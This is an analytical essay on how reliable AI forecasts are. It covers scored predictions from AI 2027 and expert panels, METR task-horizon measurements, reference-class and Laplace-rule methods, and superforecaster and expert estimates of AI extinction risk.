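The AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so the pace was about a third.

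Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The main results were uneven:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had a score of 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although companies disclose too little for outsiders to be sure about the largest training runs.
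- AI sped up research at AI companies less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally instead, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. However, seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative than measures of ability.

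The accuracy of the task time horizon forecast depends on which version one grades. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the forecasting model behind the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error. Readers who relied on the published graph therefore expected much faster progress than the model implied.

The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 accurate. These included AI agents that could book a trip or order food but struggled to attract many users, and coding agents that became common among programmers. One exception was how far the leading company was ahead of its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the authors now estimate at up to two months. Descriptions like these are harder to grade than numbers, and independent judges might have been less generous.

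If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. But this assumes that a pace measured over nine months would continue for years, and the 2025 results cannot show whether it will.

### The task time horizon in 2026

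The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median expert expected AGI in 2050, makes forecasts about AI every month. It had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it, and it also surveys members of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That result was already within half an hour of all three median forecasts for the end of the year.

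The panel's figure is close to what a slow trend would give. Before 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months over the long run, but about every four months more recently. From 1.5 hours in April, the slower pace would lead to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, and the faster pace to about 6.4 hours. A trend baseline therefore depends on which trend is used. It also depends on the starting point, since a four-month doubling time from the May result would lead to about 12 hours by the end of the year.

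Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had already made a similar mistake that year. On 14 January 2026, when the record horizon at a 50% success rate (which is longer than the horizon at 80%) was about five hours, she forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised this because recent progress looked faster. Less than two months later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She then guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

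However, the measurements had become much less precise. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimates a horizon by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve to the AI's success rate as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has little data on where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR's set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

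METR has warned since 8 May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people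 at judging philosophical arguments.

This makes the panel's question harder to settle than it appeared in April. A model may have a different horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones, so the resolution criteria have to specify the version of the test. The choice of version matters more for the path in *AI 2027* than for the experts' forecast of 3.5 hours, which the old tasks could measure. In the central version of that path, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is about 35 times the experts' forecast and too long for the old tasks to have confirmed.

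### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel also tried to forecast a major scientific breakthrough. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when LEAP surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. The experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

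The experts put the probability at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. If that proof meets the panel's criteria, the Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040.

The forecasts are close to what one would get by ignoring AI. One problem has been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Several of the panelists with low forecasts relied on this record. Many of those with high forecasts cited AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks, or a statement in January 2025 by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. That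 problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

On the other side, one expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. Others argued that these problems need new concepts, while an olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. These arguments were reasonable, but seventeen months after the president's remark they had turned out to be wrong for at least one problem.

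The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A planner who looked only at the median would have missed the substantial group who thought a solution was quite likely.

The forecast's score also depends on the written rules. The Clay institute requires a solution to have been published for at least two years before it awards a prize, and its one award so far came more than seven years after publication. Many panelists with low forecasts thought this delay made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. If the rules require an award, the 10% forecast for 2027 will score well even though AI helped to solve a problem in 2026. One panelist also read the rules as requiring a contribution "likely not producible without AI", which is hard to judge for a proof that people and machines worked on together.

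Other forecasters answered narrower versions of the question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In mid-2026, the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035. On the same site, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. The forecast was 38% in November 2025.

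In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said the Millennium question had not felt harder than others, but that only the accuracy of people's answers would show whether it was.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems also make forecasts, and researchers score them against people. ForecastBench regularly gives language models new questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the answers cannot be in their training data. About half the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

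In ForecastBench's October 2025 results, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. If the models kept improving at their past rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Metaculus runs a similar comparison, now called FutureEval, in which automated forecasters compete with professionals. The professionals won every quarter from July 2024 to June 2025. Models have improved quickly since then, so anyone choosing between AI and human forecasters should check current scores.

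Few of these questions concern AI itself. A model that matches superforecasters on share prices and elections may still misjudge AI progress, as the superforecasters did in 2022.

### Which questions went well

Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead did best. These questions have a recent score to start from, several past results to show a trend, and a maximum that limits how wrong a forecast can be. For example, a SWE-bench Verified score that starts at 55% can rise by at most 45 percentage points. Revenue has no maximum, and the forecasters who did well on benchmarks were off by almost half when forecasting it.

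Forecasts did badly on benchmarks three years ahead, on AI companies' revenue, and probably on the mathematical breakthrough. People underestimated AI's performance in olympiad mathematics, its cybersecurity scores and revenue, but overestimated software repair scores and public concern, so forecasters cannot correct these errors by raising every forecast. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures, but slightly slower revenue growth.

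This evidence rests on about thirty results: four from the tournament, ten from the AI Digest survey, fifteen from *AI 2027* and one or two from the panel. Several overlap, since the survey and *AI 2027* both included SWE-bench Verified and company revenue, and most concern a single year. The large number of respondents does not make up for this, because 421 people forecasting the same seven measures still give only seven outcomes to learn from.

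Seven outcomes are weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a forecaster gives a perfectly calibrated 80% range for each outcome, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least two will fall outside their ranges. A forecaster with two misses may therefore be perfectly calibrated, and it would take many more resolved questions to tell.

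## First test: how soon and how often the answer arrives

Cycle time is the length of one round of forecast, result and correction. It is somewhat longer than the forecasting horizon, because someone has to publish the result and the forecaster has to work out what went wrong. Planners always act on a forecast before they know its result, so the important thing is whether forecasters have had a chance to learn from earlier questions of the same type.

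Two other spans of time limit how much they can learn. One is the time left before the decision. The other is the useful life of the measure, the period in which it still tracks what the planner cares about. Suppose the labour ministry has to decide at the end of 2028 how many training places to pay for. It could ask for any of these forecasts:

| Forecast | One cycle | Useful life of the measure | New rounds completed by the end of 2028 |
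|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on a new coding benchmark, six months ahead | About 6 months | About 2 years | 4 |
| Change in the number of US software developers, one year ahead | A little over 1 year | Decades | 1 |
| Number of US software developers in 2040 | About 14 years | Decades | 0 |
| Whether AGI will exist by 2050 | Up to 24 years | Unclear | 0 |

Earlier rounds also count if conditions were similar. Forecasters can check how well people predicted developer jobs in the 2010s, but AI had little effect on those jobs then. The ministry therefore gets the most practice predicting the benchmark, the measure it cares about least.

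### Why feedback matters

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives people quick and accurate feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor known for predicting which hospital patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. Because his forecasts kept coming true, he wrongly concluded that he could detect the disease early.

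Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, wrote a joint paper in 2009 on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that it can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of their intuitions even when these conditions are not met.

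Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, applied this research to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They listed ten features of tasks that experts do well, such as repetition, feedback and problems that can be split into parts. Only one of these, that people expect some errors, clearly applied to predicting AI. Most people who predict a date for human-level AI never get feedback on their predictions.

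Forecasters can soon check their predictions about the next year of AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most, including his own, had predicted slower progress than occurred. He can now correct for that. But quick feedback can mislead. Someone who forecasts scores on SWE-bench Verified soon learns whether the forecasts were right, but doesn't learn from the scores that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests.

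### How many results it takes

Suppose a forecaster has said 70% on n occasions, and the events happened 70% of the time. The 95% margin of error around that frequency is about 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For a margin of 10 percentage points, n has to be 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.1², or about 81. A margin of 5 points takes about 323 forecasts. These numbers cover only forecasts of 70%, so checking the whole scale takes several times as many.

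A forecaster who answers 81 three-month questions in parallel would have the results in three months, but at one question a year the same number would take until 2107.

This calculation assumes that the results are independent, but results for questions about AI are often correlated. If their average correlation is ρ, n results are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 81 questions are equivalent to 9, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 30. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Five hundred questions about language models in the same season would mostly show whether the forecaster had judged that season's progress correctly. Covering unrelated subjects or repeating the exercise over several seasons is better.

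Running many questions at once has become much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. We don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on other kinds of question, and using AI forecasters doesn't make the outcomes known any sooner.

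### How accuracy falls with the horizon

Much of the pessimism about long-range forecasts comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The specialists in the book forecast mostly one to five years ahead, and their accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. They also struggled to beat outsiders, or simple base rates, when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and the economy. Some readers concluded that forecasting more than three to five years ahead is futile. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reply in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book had no data on that question.

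In a side project that few people had expected to work, Tetlock asked political specialists in 1988 and 1997 how likely it was that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022, enough time had passed to score all the answers.

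In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers measured how well people had distinguished countries that changed from those that did not. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case of change received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without change. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

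| Questions | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists in nuclear weapons | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession | Specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists were almost as accurate at 25 years as at five. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. They also beat two simple baselines at 10 and 25 years, even though one baseline was unfairly given the true frequency of change. Expertise did not help on borders, where the error grew 2.5 times as fast with the horizon.

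The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to causal regularity. A country needs certain means and motives to build nuclear weapons, and specialists know what they are. Borders change for many reasons that vary from case to case, so studying one dispute does little to help specialists predict the next.

The study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible, but not how often. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them specialists. Three of the countries changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that if Iran had built a bomb and several neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would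 have quickly disappeared.

### When the measure wears out

The 25-year forecasts could be scored because a nuclear test meant the same thing in 2022 as in 1988. Many measures don't last that long. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says one reason old forecasts are hard to check is that a government agency may measure something reliably when people make the forecast but no longer do so when it falls due.

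AI benchmarks usually stop being useful when they saturate, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. MMLU, the set of exam questions from 57 subjects that appeared in the 2022 tournament, came out in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it, and human experts about 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and that many leading models then clustered in the high 80s.

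Forecasts of MMLU scores could be checked quickly throughout, but after about three years the answers hardly mattered. Someone who predicted in 2023 that the top score would stay near 90% could have been right year after year without learning anything about AI progress.

MMLU may have become less informative even before it saturated. When researchers hid one of the answer options in its questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Newer benchmarks have not lasted longer. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, was less than a year old when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% in February 2026.

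Forecasters can get around this by forecasting something they can still measure after any one benchmark falls out of use, such as how many months a new benchmark of a given type takes to go from its first scores to 80%. Each new benchmark then adds a result to the same series.

### Dates that drift

If there is no feedback, people can revise a forecast for years without learning whether it has improved. Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that the most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and that fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Such a date is close enough to make the subject seem important, but too far away for the predictor to be proved wrong soon. They found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just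 before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument, so several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. They acknowledged the error, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the original claim ten years later.

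Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them and found that the groups differed. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 36% overall. The tendency to choose this range therefore remains after the correction, though the data are sparse.

More recent forecasts have changed too. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 50 years away, or around 2070, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of April 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from late 2026 to 2038. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033.

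ChatGPT was a good reason to change this forecast. The crowd had also grown, so the later medians partly reflect different people. But a long run of revisions in the same direction is a warning sign, because forecasters who expect their next revision to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. None of these medians can be checked against an outcome yet, so nobody can tell whether 2033 is a better forecast than 2070 was.

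Changes to a model can also move a forecast date when nothing has happened in the world. The AI Futures Project published two models alongside its scenario to forecast when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives Lifland's medians from the two models as 2027 and 2028. A month later, Lifland changed the models after feedback from readers, and the medians became 2029 and 2030.

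The project also found a bug in the code, which it estimates had moved one model's date about nine months earlier. The model assumed that AI would gradually speed up its own development. In the project's example, AI speeds up progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Halfway, the speed-up should have been 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06.

At the end of 2025 the project replaced both models. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), it moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had switched to a new version of METR's task time horizon.

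To its credit, the project published its code, errors and revisions. Its ranges were also wide enough to contain the changes. After the May 2025 revision, for example, one model's 80% range ran from 2026 to 2052. But a planner who used only the medians would have changed plans three times in a year, mostly because of changes in how the project modelled AI.

### Substitutes for a result

Forecasters have several ways to score or check a forecast before the result is in. Reciprocal scoring, which the organisers of the 2022 tournament used for long-run questions, rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. If the two groups cannot talk, and each expects the other to aim for accuracy, the best strategy is usually to aim for accuracy too.

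Scoring forecasters by how close they come to another group's forecast fails when both groups share a mistake. Superforecasters in that tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Suppose one forecaster had said 3% and another 40%, and the organisers had scored them by their squared distance from the superforecasters, where lower is better. The first would have scored 0.00005 and the second 0.14. But AI did reach gold level, so their Brier scores would have been 0.94 and 0.36, and the second forecaster would have done better.

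The tournament's forecasts for later in the century therefore have little support beyond agreement among forecasters. After the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which notes that nobody has tested superforecasters over such a long period. The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares such forecasts to opinion polls. The comparison is fair, but a poll of careful people can still be useful when nothing better is available.

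Intermediate milestones are another substitute. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, but 80,000 Hours judges that AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. Results like these show whether people are underestimating the pace of progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute found in the 2022 tournament that they are a poor guide to whose long-run forecasts to trust. Milestones help more when people with rival views of the future assign them very different probabilities.

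Prediction markets can cover distant events. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on the play-money market Manifold, runs until 2100 and at one point gave an expected date of 2036. In real-money markets, interest lowers the price of long-dated contracts. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 24 years if an event happens. At 4% interest, that dollar is worth about 39 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of the event will not pay more, and the price will look like a probability of 39%.

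Long shots have the opposite problem. If a market prices an event at 5% and a trader knows it is impossible, betting against it turns 95 cents into a dollar over 24 years, a return of about 0.2% a year. Few people will bother, so the price stays too high. Paying interest on stakes would reduce both problems, but traders could still profit sooner by betting on what other traders will think next year than by waiting for the event.

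Consistency between a person's forecasts is the only thing we can check without waiting for outcomes. If an event has the same chance f each year, independently, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63% over a century. People get this wrong when they average the yearly chances, which gives 1%, or add them, which gives 100%. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% within 5 years should put it at about 41% within 25, or explain why the risk will fall. Forecasts that pass this check can still be wrong, but if they fail it, at least one of them must be.

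### A rule for applying the test

Planners can count the available rounds by dividing the time left before the decision, or the remaining life of the measure if that is shorter, by the cycle time. They should then add any rounds that forecasters have already completed under similar conditions.

- With three or more rounds, a probability forecast should lead, and planners should check it against as many unrelated results as they can collect.
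- With one or two, they should use a probability with a wide range and also test the plan against scenarios.
- With none, they should plan with scenarios and treat any probability as an opinion. The exception is a question on which people have beaten simple baselines at a similar horizon, as specialists did with nuclear weapons.

The threshold of three is a judgement. The first round reveals an error, the second tests the correction, and the third shows whether the correction still works. Under this rule, the labour ministry would use a probability for next year's benchmark score, both a probability and scenarios for next year's developer jobs, and scenarios for jobs in 2040.

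Several signs suggest that someone has relied on a probability where this rule calls for scenarios:

- The date keeps moving although no result has come in.
- The only evidence for a long-range number is a good record on short-range questions.
- The measure will probably saturate before the deadline.
- The deadline is near, but nobody has written down what would count as a yes.

An example of the last sign is the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn with predictions for the next twelve months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), describes how Benaich grades them a year later. Benaich judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. This yearly cycle is good practice, but the latest list ends with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI, so people will be able to dispute the result even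 though it is due within a year.

The opposite mistake is to refuse to give a probability just because the date is far away. In one of the long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy collected, forecasters in 1980 expected the world's population to reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Populations change slowly, and most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

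## Second test: whether there are past cases to count

Demographers in 1980 could forecast the population of 2000 because they had decades of births and deaths to count. Few questions about AI have a similar record. A forecaster usually has to decide which past events are similar enough to count, see how often the outcome occurred among them, and adjust for whatever is different this time. Two forecasters can both count correctly and still get different answers because they chose different past events.

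### Choosing a reference class

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by looking at past accidents among drivers in the same city, and then among drivers of the same age or with the same type of car. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough for setting premiums.

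Forecasters have more choice about which past cases to count when they predict political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so they had no earlier departures from which to estimate the chance that Greece would leave. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that a forecaster could instead count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

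Suppose a planner wants the chance that the top score on a new coding benchmark will pass 80% within 18 months, and that eight of ten earlier coding benchmarks did so. The raw frequency is 80%, but frequencies from small classes tend to be too extreme. Three successes in three cases, for example, would give 100%. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so k successes in n cases give (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 9/12, or 75%. Someone else might count only the four benchmarks whose designers tried to prevent memorisation. If two of those passed 80% in time, the same correction gives 3/6, or 50%.

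Both choices are reasonable, and a planner can use the two answers as a range. Writing down the classes before working out their answers makes it harder to keep only the one that confirms what the planner already believed.

### Using a trend as a reference class

A long series of measurements can serve as a reference class even if the value to be forecast has never been seen before. The forecaster treats each past year as a case, extends the trend from that year over the same length of time as the new forecast, and notes the error. The spread of these errors shows how wide the new range should be.

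*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, reports that the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, or about a third a year on average. Someone forecasting the price two years ahead therefore has about thirty separate two-year periods in the past to check.

A trend is good evidence only about the quantity it measures. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, but rate specific dates for AGI low. Better AI needs computing power, but having more of it does not guarantee AGI. The fourth test covers how often technologies jump away from their trends.

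### Laplace's rule for events without precedent

An event that has never happened may still be possible, even though its frequency so far is zero. To estimate the probability of such an event, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that it has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If the chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). The average probability of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that m more failures will follow n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

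m / (n + m + 1).

Historians of AI usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a trial, researchers have failed 70 times to build AI that matches people at virtually every cognitive task. The rule gives a probability of success of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten.

The same formula gives a trend that has held for n years a chance of almost exactly 50% of holding for another n.

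Davidson found two problems with applying Laplace's rule to AGI. With one-year trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for an ambitious project. These early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of success within ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

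The choice of time unit matters much less after 70 years of failure. The rule gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years if we count in months and 11% if we count in decades. But its optimistic starting assumption still raises the answer, because only the past failures lower the estimate.

### Counting research effort or computing power

Davidson's remedy was to choose the chance of success in the first trial from evidence about other projects. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. Davidson looked at four reference classes:

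- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he takes 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He assumes that there have been two, which puts the first-year chance below 1/130.
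- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If each had a high chance of success, the world should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade. This suggests a chance below 1/100.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solved about one in 170 of the open ones each year. The data are the best of the four, but Davidson considers this class the least relevant.

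He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all of the arguments fairly weak.

Counting years also ignores how much work goes into each one. Davidson therefore tried treating each 1% increase in cumulative AI research as a trial. He assumed that the fields behind his estimates had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930. AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 years of research in those fields. This increases the number of past failed trials, but also the number of future trials.

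The table applies his method to the ten years from the end of 2026, assuming that AI research has always grown by 11% a year and continues to do so.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next ten years, counting years | Chance of AGI in the next ten years, counting research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

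Counting research instead of years makes no difference to Laplace's answer but roughly doubles the answer for someone who expected AGI to take centuries.

Defining trials by computing power raises the figures further. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system. Davidson estimated that this amount had doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. He expected another 11 doublings by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 21 if it cost $100 billion. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% for the $100 million run and 13% for the $100 billion run. He raised his central estimate for this method to 15%, mainly because early failures are weak evidence if no computer at the time was powerful enough to succeed.

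His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research and 15% when counting computing power. He combined them into an estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated explanation of the report, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of independent trials. He tried models in which AGI requires completing several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of those in his own model.

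A more serious limitation is that he deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to human ability. In 2021 he thought this made his short-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. By late 2026 AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so the omission now probably makes the figures too low. They are only a starting point, because they leave out most of what people have learned since 2021.

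### Extinction and rival reference classes

The hardest question for this test is whether AI will cause human extinction. No reference class can contain an earlier human extinction, because nobody would have survived to count it.

The 2022 tournament asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. It also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. A post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median answers:

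| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The medians don't show how widely the estimates vary. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Outside the tournament, estimates for 2120 range from 0.0005% to 10%. The 10% estimate, from the philosopher Toby Ord, also covers disasters that permanently destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone.

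Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

Four months of debate had barely moved either group, so the organisers tried a more intensive method. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people who disagreed strongly. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says that the worried participants put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours on the subject, they had come to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates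 hardly converged. They also said how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. On average, learning the answer to even the most useful question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two sides agreed on more than these numbers suggest, and much of their dispute was about how soon AI would cause harm. Both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

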